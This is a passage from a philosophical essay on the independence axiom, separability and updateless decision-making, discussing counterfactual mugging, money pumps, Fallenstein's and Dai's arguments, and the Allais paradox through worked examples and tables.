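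*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports Machina's objection that the argument for independence nearly assumes its conclusion. Someone who violates independence already denies that part of a lottery can be evaluated without regard to the rest. Separability requires an agent who has reached one part of a decision tree to evaluate it in just this way, ignoring the parts left behind. The paper finds this objection persuasive and concludes that separability isn't a very attractive restriction on choice over time.

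Machina also proposes how such an agent should rank its options after a chance event. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, he derives the later preferences from the earlier ones by conditioning on the risk the agent has borne. Under this proposal, the couple still evaluate each city after the bad news as the fallback in a lottery with an 80% chance of California. Atlanta scores 18.04 and Boston 17.2, so they then prefer Atlanta and need no resolve to go there.

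The complaint is fair, but giving up separability has a drawback, as the couple's case shows. If Bob gets the job, they move to California under both plans. If he doesn't, their preferred plan takes them to Atlanta and the alternative takes them to Boston, which they like better. So by their own ranking of the cities, the plan they prefer is never better than the alternative and is sometimes worse. Their preference for it violates what Gustafsson calls the Strong Principle of Eventwise Dominance, which he uses in one of his arguments for transitivity. An agent that prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million doesn't have this problem with its final outcomes, because each option sometimes pays more than the other.

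The couple can reply that their ranking of cities applies when they are certain which city they will get. In a lottery, they also care about how the whole lottery treats each of them, which is lost when events are compared one at a time. This answer is coherent but demanding for Bob. After the bad news he has to accept the city he likes least, and his compensation is having had a chance of a better outcome. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to obey independence that doesn't depend on anyone losing money.

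### A utility function for each problem

The product of two expectations changes smoothly as the probabilities change. In both of the couple's problems, the best policy is still the best when they can also choose a city by tossing a coin. These two facts meet the conditions for using the local utility function, so we can now calculate that function.

Let a be Alice's expectation under the chosen policy and b be Bob's. A small change in the probabilities changes a by Δa and b by Δb, and so changes the product ab by very nearly b·Δa + a·Δb. Dividing by ab doesn't affect any comparison and leaves Δa/a + Δb/b. Each partner's utility thus counts in inverse proportion to what that partner already expects:

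u\*(x) = Alice's utility for x ÷ a + Bob's utility for x ÷ b.

When California is possible, the chosen policy gives a = 2.2 and b = 8.2. When it isn't, the couple chooses Boston, so a = 2 and b = 3. The results are as follows:

| City | Local utility with California possible | Local utility without it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.49 | 1.83 |
| Boston | 1.27 | 2 |
| California | 2.13 | 4.33 |

With California possible, Atlanta beats Boston by 1.49 to 1.27, so an expected-utility maximiser with the utilities in that column would choose Atlanta as the fallback. Without California, Boston beats Atlanta by 2 to 1.83. The couple's policy can be described as maximising expected utility in each of these trees.

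These functions are weighted sums of the partners' utilities, like those that fitted the two friends with the pizza. Unlike the friends' preferences, the couple's ranking determines the weights in each problem. It gives more weight to whichever partner expects less relative to the scale of his or her utilities.

The local function also has a practical use. Jaffray points out that an agent without separability can't rely on backward induction and may have to compare every whole strategy, which soon becomes infeasible as trees grow. But once the couple has found its best policy, it can give the numbers in the middle column to a sophisticated expected-utility maximiser and let that agent decide. In the Independence Money Pump, the agent would foresee keeping Atlanta, refuse the fee, and then keep Atlanta, behaving just as the updateless couple would.

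No single utility function represents both choices, because the choice of fallback requires u(Atlanta) > u(Boston) and the choice between the two cities alone requires u(Boston) > u(Atlanta).

One could try to remove the conflict by describing the outcomes more fully. Perhaps moving to Atlanta after Bob has missed out on a job is a different outcome from simply moving to Atlanta. A function could then rank Atlanta above Boston for couples with a missed offer and below it for others. But the couple's choice depends on how likely the offer was. If its probability is c, the product is

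(3 − c)(1 + 9c) with Atlanta as the fallback, and 2(3 + 7c) with Boston as the fallback.

The first exceeds the second only when c is between one third and 1. So if the couple had thought the chance of an offer was 20% and had to name one of the two fallbacks, they would have chosen Boston, and the job would still have fallen through. The outcomes would therefore have to include the earlier probability of an offer as well as the missed job, which comes close to describing the whole tree in each outcome.

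### Putting both problems in one tree

So far Alice and Bob have treated the two problems separately. But suppose that they plan earlier, before they know whether there will be a vacancy in California at all. With probability 0.8 there will be one, and Bob will then have the same 80% chance of an offer as before. With probability 0.2 there will be no vacancy, and they will simply choose between Atlanta and Boston. They now have to fix their choice at two nodes:

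| City if Bob applies and gets no offer | City if there is no vacancy | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | Atlanta | 2.36 | 6.76 | 15.95 |
| Boston | Atlanta | 2.2 | 7.08 | 15.58 |
| Atlanta | Boston | 2.16 | 7.16 | 15.47 |
| Boston | Boston | 2 | 7.48 | 14.96 |

The policy in the third row combines the couple's two earlier answers by moving them to Atlanta after a failed application and to Boston if there is no vacancy. But they prefer to move to Atlanta in both cases, because Bob's good prospects now count across the whole tree, so Alice's claim covers both remaining cases.

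The local utilities at this policy are about 1.42 for Atlanta, 1.29 for Boston and 2.33 for California, and the same utilities fit both nodes. In every branch of this tree, the couple chooses as an expected-utility maximiser with a mild preference for Atlanta over Boston would. The conflict between the two problems has disappeared, although the couple still ranks lotteries by multiplying expectations and still violates independence.

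The violation disappeared because the choice without California is now one branch of a larger lottery, and an updateless couple evaluates it as part of that lottery. Similarly, an agent that is updateless over everything it may face makes a single choice of policy, in one tree that contains all its possible problems. The first-order result then needs to be applied only once, and the utility function it yields fits every choice the agent will ever make. For this agent, being representable in that one tree is the same as being representable in every problem it might face.

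To find the violation, we have to change the agent's prior or its options. If we remove California from the tree, the couple moves to Boston. If we keep the options but lower the probability of a vacancy from 0.8 to 0.1, the best policy is Boston at both nodes, with a product of 7.12. An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed preference between the cities would not change its choice at a node just because the node had become more or less likely. The couple does, so it would need a new utility function for each prior. An observer who sees only one couple with one prior cannot notice this, but one who compared many such couples, starting with different prospects, might.

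This explains how the couple can look like an expected-utility maximiser without accepting Hammond's premises. His theorem requires one rule that covers every possible finite tree, so that the proof can compare what the agent does in different trees. Hammond still uses an unrestricted domain of trees in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). But an agent that chooses a policy only once never acts in the other trees. Since its actual conduct includes no conflicting choices, consistency between its choices gives it no reason to adopt independence, and we can't tell from its conduct that it hasn't adopted independence.

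The result still depends on the conditions that it needed in a small tree. The agent's ranking must be complete, transitive and smooth, and the agent must be able to randomise between policies for free. The couple can show what happens without the last condition if we set the probability of a vacancy at one half:

| City if Bob applies and gets no offer | City if there is no vacancy | Product |
|---|---|---|
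| Boston | Atlanta | 12.00 |
| Atlanta | Atlanta | 11.96 |
| Atlanta | Boston | 11.76 |
| Boston | Boston | 11.60 |

A couple without a coin now chooses Boston at one node and Atlanta at the other. The only utility functions that fit this policy give the two cities equal utility, and these would allow any of the four policies. With a free coin, the couple would do slightly better by aiming for a 45% chance of ending up in Atlanta. At that probability, the two cities have equal local utility. The mother who pays a penny to toss a coin is a worse case, because no utility function that values her pennies fits her policy.

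The function also doesn't describe the agent's choices in problems to which it gave no probability. A node with prior probability zero adds nothing to either partner's expectation, so all choices there are equally good under the couple's ranking of policies. If someone surprises the agent with such a problem, it needs a further rule to choose, and its choice may reveal preferences that were hidden in the larger tree.

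If the couple did anticipate everything, Bob is the one who loses out. When the probability of a vacancy is 0.8 and there turns out to be none, he moves to Atlanta because of a job he never had the chance to apply for. A couple that considered only the options still open at that point would choose Boston.

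## Counterfactual mugging: paying after the coin has landed

Alice and Bob rank policies in a way that violates independence, yet within one tree they choose as a utility maximiser would. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent's ranking of policies satisfies every VNM axiom, but the agent appears to give away money for nothing when it pays after the coin has landed.

### A hundred dollars for nothing

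In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Nothing else depends on what you do now.

| Policy | If tails | If heads | Expected gain |
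|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is clearly better. After it, paying loses you $100 and gets you nothing. Nesov rules out the usual ways of justifying the payment. If you had known about the offer, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but you first hear of it after the coin has landed. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to build. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that if physics contains many parallel worlds, hardly any of them contain a version of you that received the $10,000.

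A resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep, so it refuses. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory (which counts only what an act brings about) and evidential decision theory (which also counts what the act is evidence for) both recommend refusing. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. An updateless agent still uses the probabilities it had before the toss, so it pays.

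A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are away, so your neighbour buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owe him $100. But you have a friendship to protect, and he might have given you the prize whether or not you would have paid for a losing ticket. Neither is true of Omega, so feelings about the neighbour don't tell us much about the original case.

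A symmetrical version gives a better reason to pay. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands. An agent that obeys separability considers only what its act can still change. Paying now can't alter what it would have done on the other result, so it refuses on both results and gets nothing. If sure losses count against cyclic preferences, this one should count against separability too.

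### One utility function for both choices

Suppose the updateless agent's utility is its gain in dollars. The paying policy then maximises expected utility in Nesov's problem. The agent keeps its money when a stranger asks for $100 and no coin or predictor is involved, and the same function fits that choice. The dean's candidate and the couple each needed different functions for different trees, but this agent needs only one. It is representable across trees, provided that we apply the function to policies and use the agent's prior probabilities.

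An observer who tries to describe the agent's individual acts as maximising expected utility will fail. On tails, the agent knows that it can end up with $0 or −$100, and it picks −$100, which is not the best remaining outcome under any utility function that values money. In the earlier cases, it was easier to fit a utility function to a single run than to a whole policy, but here the act makes sense only as part of the policy.

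Paying doesn't violate independence, even though the agent prefers $0 to −$100 and also prefers the gamble that contains −$100. Independence is about mixing the same third lottery into two others. Paying gives ½(−$100) + ½($10,000), while refusing gives ½($0) + ½($0). The heads halves differ because Omega pays according to the agent's policy, so the axiom doesn't apply to this pair, and the agent has given up only separability.

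In an ordinary decision tree, like those in the earlier examples, the outcome at the end of a path depends only on the events and choices along that path. Such a tree can't show Omega's role, because the outcome on heads depends on what the agent would choose on tails. We can draw the problem as a tree by putting the choice of policy before the toss, but then the agent has nothing left to decide when the coin lands. Hammond's theorem concerns ordinary trees, so the agent that pays is not a counterexample to it.

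Predictors also spoil the test that exposed the couple, whose choice at a node changed when the node became less likely. Suppose that Omega's coin lands tails with probability q. The paying policy is worth

10,000(1 − q) − 100q dollars,

which is positive only if q is below 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent that maximises expected dollars therefore pays on tails if tails had a probability of 0.9 and refuses if it had a probability of 0.995. Its choice at the node depends on how likely the node was, although its ranking satisfies independence.

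The prior has to cover other predictors as well. Another commenter invents No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is better only when 4,950(1 − p) exceeds 10,000p, which requires p to be below about 0.331. An updateless agent gives No-mega the same weight even after meeting Omega.

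### Fallenstein's lookup tables

The agent that pays satisfies independence because we gave it a utility function. It could instead have ranked policies as Alice and Bob do, by multiplying two expectations. We need a reason why a ranking of policies should satisfy independence. Hammond's argument doesn't provide one, because it depends on separability.

*Why you must maximize expected utility* (Fallenstein, 2012) gives a reason for doing so that doesn't depend on money pumps. Benja Fallenstein had wondered why an agent couldn't violate independence whenever nobody could exploit it. She came to think that the axioms describe what it takes to have a consistent direction in which to steer the future.

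She imagines an ideal reasoner that works out in advance what it would do in every conceivable situation and writes the answers in a lookup table, so its only choice is which complete table to adopt. People can't do this, so she imagines a genie that does it for them. You write down a formula, and the genie uses it to choose the best available table. The formula ranks probability distributions over outcomes, where an outcome includes everything about the world that matters to you and nothing else.

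Fallenstein argues for independence with a bet. On Saturday Omega will toss a fair coin. You win $10,000 if you correctly bet on heads, $100 if you correctly bet on tails, and $1 if you are wrong. But there is a 3% chance that Omega will be called away, cancel the game and send you a book. You would bet on heads if you knew that Omega was staying, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew that it was leaving, so you should bet on heads now. She compares this with the rule that if one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already think the hypothesis more likely than you do. She thinks the same holds for how attractive a course of action seems.

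Fallenstein's argument applies to an event only if both actions lead to the same distribution over outcomes when the event happens, and neither action affects how likely the event is. Omega being called away meets both conditions. In the mugging, the coin landing heads doesn't meet the first, because a policy of paying then yields $10,000 and a policy of refusing yields nothing. So an agent can accept Fallenstein's argument and still pay.

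The couple does. If Bob gets the job, they go to California under either plan, and their choice of fallback has no effect on his chances. Both conditions hold, so by Fallenstein's reasoning they should choose Boston as the fallback. They don't, because they never evaluate the fallback by itself.

*On The Independence Axiom* accepts that independence is almost trivially true for a genie that surveys all possible histories at once, but objects that real agents make their decisions over time. This concedes too much to Fallenstein, because Alice and Bob could write a formula that tells the genie to multiply their expectations, and the genie would apply it while surveying all the histories at once. Comparing whole plans at once lets California influence the choice between Atlanta and Boston. Fallenstein excludes their formula only when she asks which action is better given each way the event could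 turn out.

Her other argument depends on how outcomes are defined. In her example, a parent with one old car and two children would rather toss a coin than choose between them, like the mother with the treat. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to give the car to whichever child their crazy old kindergarten teacher said had behaved better, if either answer were equally likely. A parent who would still prefer the coin must care about something besides the probabilities. In that case "I tossed a coin and the younger child got the car" is a different outcome from "I decided that the younger child would get the car", and the preference is consistent with independence.

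If outcomes can be this detailed, it is unclear what the axiom still forbids. Fallenstein acknowledges this, but replies that although you may care about any feature of the world, you don't in fact care about most of them. She also excludes features that depend on which agent is choosing. If two AI systems had the same values but each cared about whether *it* could blow up the Earth, they could come into conflict, so they wouldn't be aiming for the same outcomes.

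*On The Independence Axiom* objects that if an outcome can include any context or feeling, no pattern of choices can violate independence, so the axiom can't be used to criticise anyone. Fallenstein's reply answers part of this objection. If someone says they care only about how much money they end up with, that settles what counts as an outcome for them, and their choices between gambles can then violate the axiom.

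It doesn't deal with the couple, who care about the chance that Bob had. Fallenstein denies that someone having had a 50% chance is a property of the world, but she accepts that someone having *assigned* a 50% chance is one. The couple can therefore include in each outcome the probability they assigned to Bob's offer. This makes their choices fit the axiom but, as before, comes close to writing the whole tree into each outcome. Fallenstein writes that if you want to steer towards a probability distribution instead of an outcome, "something has gone terribly wrong". This states her disagreement with people who think Bob's prospects matter in themselves, but it doesn't give an argument against their view.

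### From vaccines to a single decision

Wei Dai had raised doubts about independence on the same forum three years before Fallenstein wrote, in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009). Dai finds the axiom reasonable when the uncertainty is about what the world is like. Only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what you prefer in this one. This reasoning doesn't carry over to indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, because two places in the same world can both be actual.

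In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Since neither of you can tell who is the original, you both press the same button, and it should be C.

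Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to be the one. If you both press A, or both press B, there is an even chance that neither of you is protected. If you both press C, one of you certainly is. If we describe the outcome as the vaccine that you yourself get, then C is an even mixture of A and B, because you are equally likely to be the original or the copy. You prefer this mixture to both of its parts, which violates independence, just as the mother's preference for a coin toss does.

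We can instead describe the outcome as what both of us get. Pressing C then leads to a new outcome, in which each vaccine goes to one of us, and the conflict disappears. Fallenstein later recommended this remedy to the parent. Dai points out a drawback, which is that the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision, and he had wanted to know what such probabilities mean.

In the comments, Nesov argued that the problem extends beyond indexical uncertainty. He called independence an approximation that fails once agents can study what would have happened in other possible worlds, because they can then in effect trade with agents in those worlds, as you do with Omega. Dai inferred that all such agents might adopt one compromise set of preferences, and noted that these preferences need not have the expected-utility form. When Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle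 this, Nesov suggested considering whole strategies instead of individual actions, "so that there is only one global decision".

Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later. In a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, he recalls that this discussion informed the theory, and that the version he wrote up still used expected utility maximisation to handle mathematical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you haven't worked out, such as what a program will print. In his original note he called this use of expected utility "a temporary placeholder", and as far as he knows the problem is still open. Dai therefore assumed expected utility rather than deriving it from the idea of choosing without updating.

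In December 2022 Scott Garrabrant concluded that the borrowing had been a mistake. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes him as saying that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, and Garrabrant would let it have any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (Garrabrant 2022) rejects independence for agents like the couple, who may strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results.

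One participant replied that caring about other possible worlds makes sense when your decision is linked to what happens there, as it is with a predictor, but that an ordinary coin toss has no such link. Garrabrant answered that he wasn't claiming a direct connection. The usual argument for independence relies on a step that fails in cases like the mugging, so he thinks we should be open to agents that refuse the step elsewhere too. That is a good reason not to treat the step as self-evident, but it doesn't give the couple a reason to refuse it, because their fallback changes nothing in the worlds where Bob gets the job.

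Nesov goes further and argues that a consistency requirement needs at least two choices that could conflict, whereas an updateless agent makes only one, when it picks its policy. To apply the axioms, we have to ask what it would choose if most of its policies suddenly became unavailable and it took account of that, which never happens. Nesov thinks that the expected-utility form comes from agents that update, because they make many decisions in many situations and need those decisions to be consistent. If such an agent then becomes updateless, it may keep its utility function, but the reason for having one no longer applies.

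If this argument works, it also works against transitivity and completeness, since a single choice can't reveal a cycle or a gap in an agent's preferences. Nesov himself doesn't conclude that expected utility is a mistake. He thinks some kind of coherence between decisions is a natural principle in its own right, and that a theory without it is as incomplete as one under which agents update when they shouldn't.

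Fallenstein had raised the same objection to her own argument: someone trying to save the world won't face a series of similar problems, so it may not matter what they would do with other options. She answers that people need general principles because they have limited computing power and can't survey their options in advance. The genie's formula likewise has to work for whatever tables turn out to be available, and she assumes that you can't rule out any combination of lotteries. This shows that anyone who must write the rule before seeing the options needs a ranking of all lotteries. But multiplying Alice's expectation by Bob's also ranks all lotteries, so the need for a general rule doesn't favour independence.

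### What a fixed prior leaves to rank

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* thought the essay had misdescribed updateless agents. He argued that such an agent "still obeys independence when choosing a policy", and that its utility function merely applies to different things from an ordinary agent's. The essay's author agreed that an updateless agent could have such preferences, and that its odd behaviour at single nodes would then be a by-product of choosing the best policy. This description fits well the agent that pays Omega. But updateless choice doesn't guarantee that an agent has such preferences, as the example of Alice and Bob shows.

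Another participant in the exchange with Garrabrant doubted that the agent has the kind of preferences a utility function is meant to represent. The agent's prior fixes the probability of every possible world, so choosing a policy only settles which outcome occurs in which world. The VNM theorem assumes a ranking of lotteries with many different probabilities, and an agent that never changes its prior never has to compare those. On this view, its preferences need not have the expected-utility form.

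This is right about the theorem. In Nesov's problem each result of the toss has a probability of one half, so no policy gives a one-in-three chance of anything. But a version of independence remains even when the prior is fixed. The statistician Leonard Savage devised axioms that, as Fallenstein mentions, yield probabilities as well as utilities. One of them concerns two policies that have the same outcome if a certain event happens. If we replace this shared outcome with another, the preference between the policies should stay the same. We can test the couple on this without touching their 80% estimate, by changing only where they live if Bob gets the offer:

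| If Bob gets the offer | Product with Atlanta otherwise | Product with Boston otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| They move to California | 18.04 | 17.2 |
| They move to Boston | 5.72 | 6 |

Their preference reverses, so they violate the axiom under a single prior. But the test needs policies that the couple doesn't have, since in their actual problem the offer takes them to California. Nesov can therefore ask again why the second row should matter to people who will never face it.

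It doesn't matter if we only want to know whether they *may* be described as maximising expected utility, because the utilities found earlier already fit their policy. As the single-choice argument shows, this description commits them to little, since they can still rank all the other policies however they like.

Whether Alice and Bob *ought* to rank policies by expected utility depends on their reasons, and people have reasons even for choices they make only once. The couple chose Atlanta because Bob's prospects were good, and their preference reverses in the second row because his prospects are no longer good. Fallenstein would have to persuade them that Bob's prospects shouldn't count once they know he didn't get the job. The mugging can't support either side, because the agent's choice there makes a difference whichever way the coin lands. Someone could pay Omega the $100 and still think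 that Alice and Bob should move to Boston.

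## Whether an agent that keeps to its plan has kept its preferences

Planners are supposed to escape money pumps without changing their preferences. The dean's candidate keeps his full professorship (A) by refusing every offer in the Upfront Money Pump, including the last one, a free exchange for the assistant professorship (C). But he began by preferring C to A, so when he refuses that exchange, either he is choosing what he likes less or his preferences have changed.

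Gustafsson presses this dilemma in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and Elliott Thornley summarises it in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. Acting against your preferences at the moment of choice seems instrumentally irrational, that is, a poor way to get what you want. Changing your preferences may save you money, but it doesn't defend the preferences you used to have.

Gustafsson finds six ways of being resolute in the literature. One of them, the Conservative Approach, lets a plan settle only what the agent's preferences leave open, so it can't help a candidate who prefers C. The other five explain in different ways why he keeps A:

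| Approach | The candidate at the last offer |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | He prefers C, but keeps A because he planned to |
| Revision | He has preferred A to C since he adopted the plan |
| Constraint | He can no longer take C |
| Second-order | He prefers C, but has a higher-order preference for being steadfast |
| Fine-grained | He prefers keeping A and his plan to taking C and breaking it |

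If any of these is true of him and he knows it, he can count on keeping A and has no reason to pay the dean $20 at the start.

### Keeping A while preferring C

On the counter-preferential approach, the candidate acts against his preference. Gustafsson objects that final outcomes should include everything the candidate cares about, so his preferences between them should reflect all of it. If he prefers C all things considered, he has no reason to keep A.

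McClennen defends resolve on the grounds that a sophisticated agent pays to guard against its own later choices, while a resolute agent saves the money. Alice and Bob end up with Atlanta as the fallback whether they are sophisticated or resolute, but they pay a fee for it only if they are sophisticated. They are therefore better off being resolute in every event, even after Bob has lost the job.

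The philosopher David Gauthier justifies following the plan at the later node by comparing the candidate's outcome, A, with the A⁻ he would have ended up with if he had never adopted the plan. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer matters at the last offer, when the alternative to A is C.

This is a strong reply, because by then the candidate no longer needs his resolve. He refused to pay $20 at the first offer because he expected to refuse C at the last offer. If he then takes C, he keeps the $20 and gets the contract he prefers. So McClennen's argument shows that he gains from being someone who will refuse C, but not that he gains by refusing it.

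Jeremy Gillen, in his exchange with Thornley, saw nothing wrong with acting against a local preference if doing so doesn't expose the agent to a money pump. He compared resolute choice with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. When you choose, the million is already there or not, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. But the people who take only the closed box become rich. The candidate is in a similar position, except that he is his own predictor. Someone who would take only the closed box may well find his refusal reasonable, but someone who would take both will agree with Gustafsson, for much the same reason that they would take both boxes.

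Immunity to money pumps doesn't by itself show that an agent chooses well. An agent that refuses every trade can't be pumped, whatever its preferences, but refusing every trade is a poor way to get what it wants. Rabinowicz also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. If it doesn't, the agent never needed to stick to a plan to defend its preferences.

The claim that the agent prefers C at the last offer could mean that he would take C in a stand-alone choice. Anyone who rejects separability can accept this and still keep A, because they deny that the stand-alone choice settles what to do here. The claim could also mean that he prefers C after weighing everything, including his plan, but then it is hard to see why he would keep A. A defender of resolve should choose the stand-alone meaning, but then has to explain what counts in favour of A at that point.

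### New preferences or fewer options

McClennen sometimes describes resolve as a change of preference. Under this revision approach, once the candidate has adopted his plan, he prefers A to everything else on offer, so refusing C takes no effort. Gustafsson answers that if an agent must adopt new preferences to escape exploitation, the old ones still seem irrational. Nor is he worried by experiments in which people avoid being pumped continuously, because if they do so by revising their preferences, they have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument.

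The candidate might reply that he changes his preferences for only one afternoon and goes back to the old ones when he leaves the dean's office. Cyclic preferences would then be no worse than a taste for wine that you suspend when you have to drive.

Gustafsson's second objection also counts against temporary revision. The candidate adopts the plan, and thereby changes his preferences, at the first node, so the decision tree should include this change as an option, and the option may have a cost. Suppose he can change his preferences only by paying a hypnotist $30. He would then keep A but be $30 poorer, which is worse than paying the dean $20, so he pays the dean. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they force irrationality in one possible situation, so this case is enough to show that the candidate's original preferences are irrational. A candidate who can revise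 for free avoids paying the dean, but this doesn't answer the argument.

Revising preferences may seem less objectionable when they are incomplete. Perhaps the agent had no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album only because it had never compared them, and it forms one when it has to choose. Gustafsson denies that this was a preferential gap. He takes a preference to be a disposition to have a psychologically real ranking of two things if one compared them. An agent therefore has a gap only if it would rank neither the egg nor the album at least as high as the other even if it compared them. If it had to close such a gap to avoid a pump, he would call the gap irrational. This objection doesn't apply to an agent following the Caprice Rule, because it leaves the gap open.

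Under the constraint approach, the candidate can't take C once he has planned not to. This is hard to believe, since he could still pick up the pen and sign. The approach is most plausible for a person whose character rules out certain acts, as when we say an honest judge couldn't take a bribe.

But a candidate like that faces a different decision tree. If he can't take C at the third node, refusing B leads to A, which he prefers to B. Refusing the first offer then also leads to A, which he prefers to A⁻. Ordinary backward induction now recommends refusing every offer, so he needs no resolve. Gustafsson compares this case to that of Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. Tying himself up was an additional option, which a sailor without rope doesn't have.

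### Caring about the plan

The second-order approach keeps the candidate's preference for C and adds an overriding preference for being steadfast, or for not being exploited. This is a believable account of someone who feels torn. But the VNM axioms apply to his overall preferences, and Gustafsson points out that anything strong enough to decide what he does belongs in his overall preferences. Including the second-order preference there gives us the fine-grained approach.

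If the candidate cares whether he sticks to his plan, the outcomes have to be described finely enough to include whether he did. At the last offer, he chooses between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and he prefers the first. Keeping to the plan therefore doesn't go against his preferences, even though he still takes C when he has made no plan.

Gustafsson asks why anyone at the last offer would care about a plan made at the first. The reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and having made a decision is not by itself a reason to stick to it. If we ignore the plan, the candidate prefers taking C to keeping A, and he already had this preference when he made the plan.

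The candidate might instead care about not being pumped. In the dean's original scheme, he would then refuse to exchange B for A⁻ because he could have had A for free. Gustafsson calls this honouring a sunk cost, since A is no longer available for free. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate hasn't lost anything yet when he gets the first offer, but Gustafsson concludes that he should still regard A as already lost and pay the $20. The candidate can foresee that once he has refused to pay, the dean can no longer pump him, so a dislike of being pumped will give him no reason to refuse C or B.

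People care about carrying out their resolutions, though. Someone who decided in January to run a marathon may want to finish it partly because they said they would, and it seems harsh to call that irrational. But this concern may be too weak to stop every money pump. If keeping a plan is worth $500 to the candidate, it protects him against cycles in which he prefers each option to the next by less than $500, but not against cycles with wider margins. To be safe from every pump, he would have to value keeping his plans above any amount of anything else, which would violate continuity.

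### The Allais lotteries

The fine-grained approach is one use of a general way to remove violations of the axioms, which is to describe the outcomes in more detail. The best-known case is a set of lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
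| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because they don't want to give up a sure $1 million for a gamble that might leave them with nothing. They also prefer L4 to L3 because they will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

These preferences violate independence. On the first eleven tickets, L3 is identical to L1 and L4 is identical to L2. On tickets 12 to 100, L1 and L2 both give $1 million, while L3 and L4 both give nothing. Independence implies that changing a prize that both lotteries in a pair share shouldn't affect which one the agent prefers.

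We can also show that no utility function for money fits. Let $0 have utility 0. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

u($1 million) > 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.89·u($1 million),

so 0.11·u($1 million) must exceed 0.10·u($5 million). Preferring L4 to L3 requires 0.10·u($5 million) to exceed 0.11·u($1 million).

Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, thinks that the preferences can be rational without violating the axiom. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L2 gets nothing when they could have had a million for certain, and may be much more disappointed than someone who draws it in L4. If so, the two outcomes are different. Suppose we give "$0 after passing up a sure million" a utility of −10 and assign 0 to an ordinary $0, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million:

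| Lottery | Expected utility if every $0 is the same | Expected utility with the separate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| L4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

L1 now beats L2, and L4 still beats L3. With these utilities for money, L1 beats L2 only if passing up the million and getting nothing is extremely bad, with a utility below −9. If $5 million were worth only 1.2, a utility below −1 would be enough.

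Disappointment can't explain every such choice. Another commenter imagines that the money goes to a charity and that the chooser never learns the result. One participant said they would still choose the sure million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, but Thornley knew of no study that had tested this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar example in which the draw takes place after your death and the money goes to your children, who may never hear about the lottery. You might still prefer the predictable option, so the textbook describes the bad outcome as "£0 and incurred avoidable risk", which can be true even if nobody feels anything.

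### What a richer description costs

The objection to Fallenstein also applies to redescription. If outcomes may include any context, no behaviour can violate independence. *On The Independence Axiom* adds that if outcomes include only tangible things, such as money or years of life, the axiom does rule out some behaviour, but people with Allais preferences violate it.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that expected utility theory rules out no behaviour by itself, because any behaviour might be what someone wants, but argues that many respectable scientific theories can't be tested without background assumptions either. We often have good evidence about what people want. For example, players at a world chess championship want to win, so we can ask whether their moves serve that aim.

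A particular redescription can also have testable consequences. Suppose passing up a sure $1 million and getting nothing has a utility of −10 in every choice. Then the same person will refuse to exchange a sure $1 million for a chance of $5 million unless the risk of getting nothing is below one in twelve. If they accept a risk of one in five, those utilities are wrong. The theory becomes empty only if we respond to each failed prediction by inventing another outcome.

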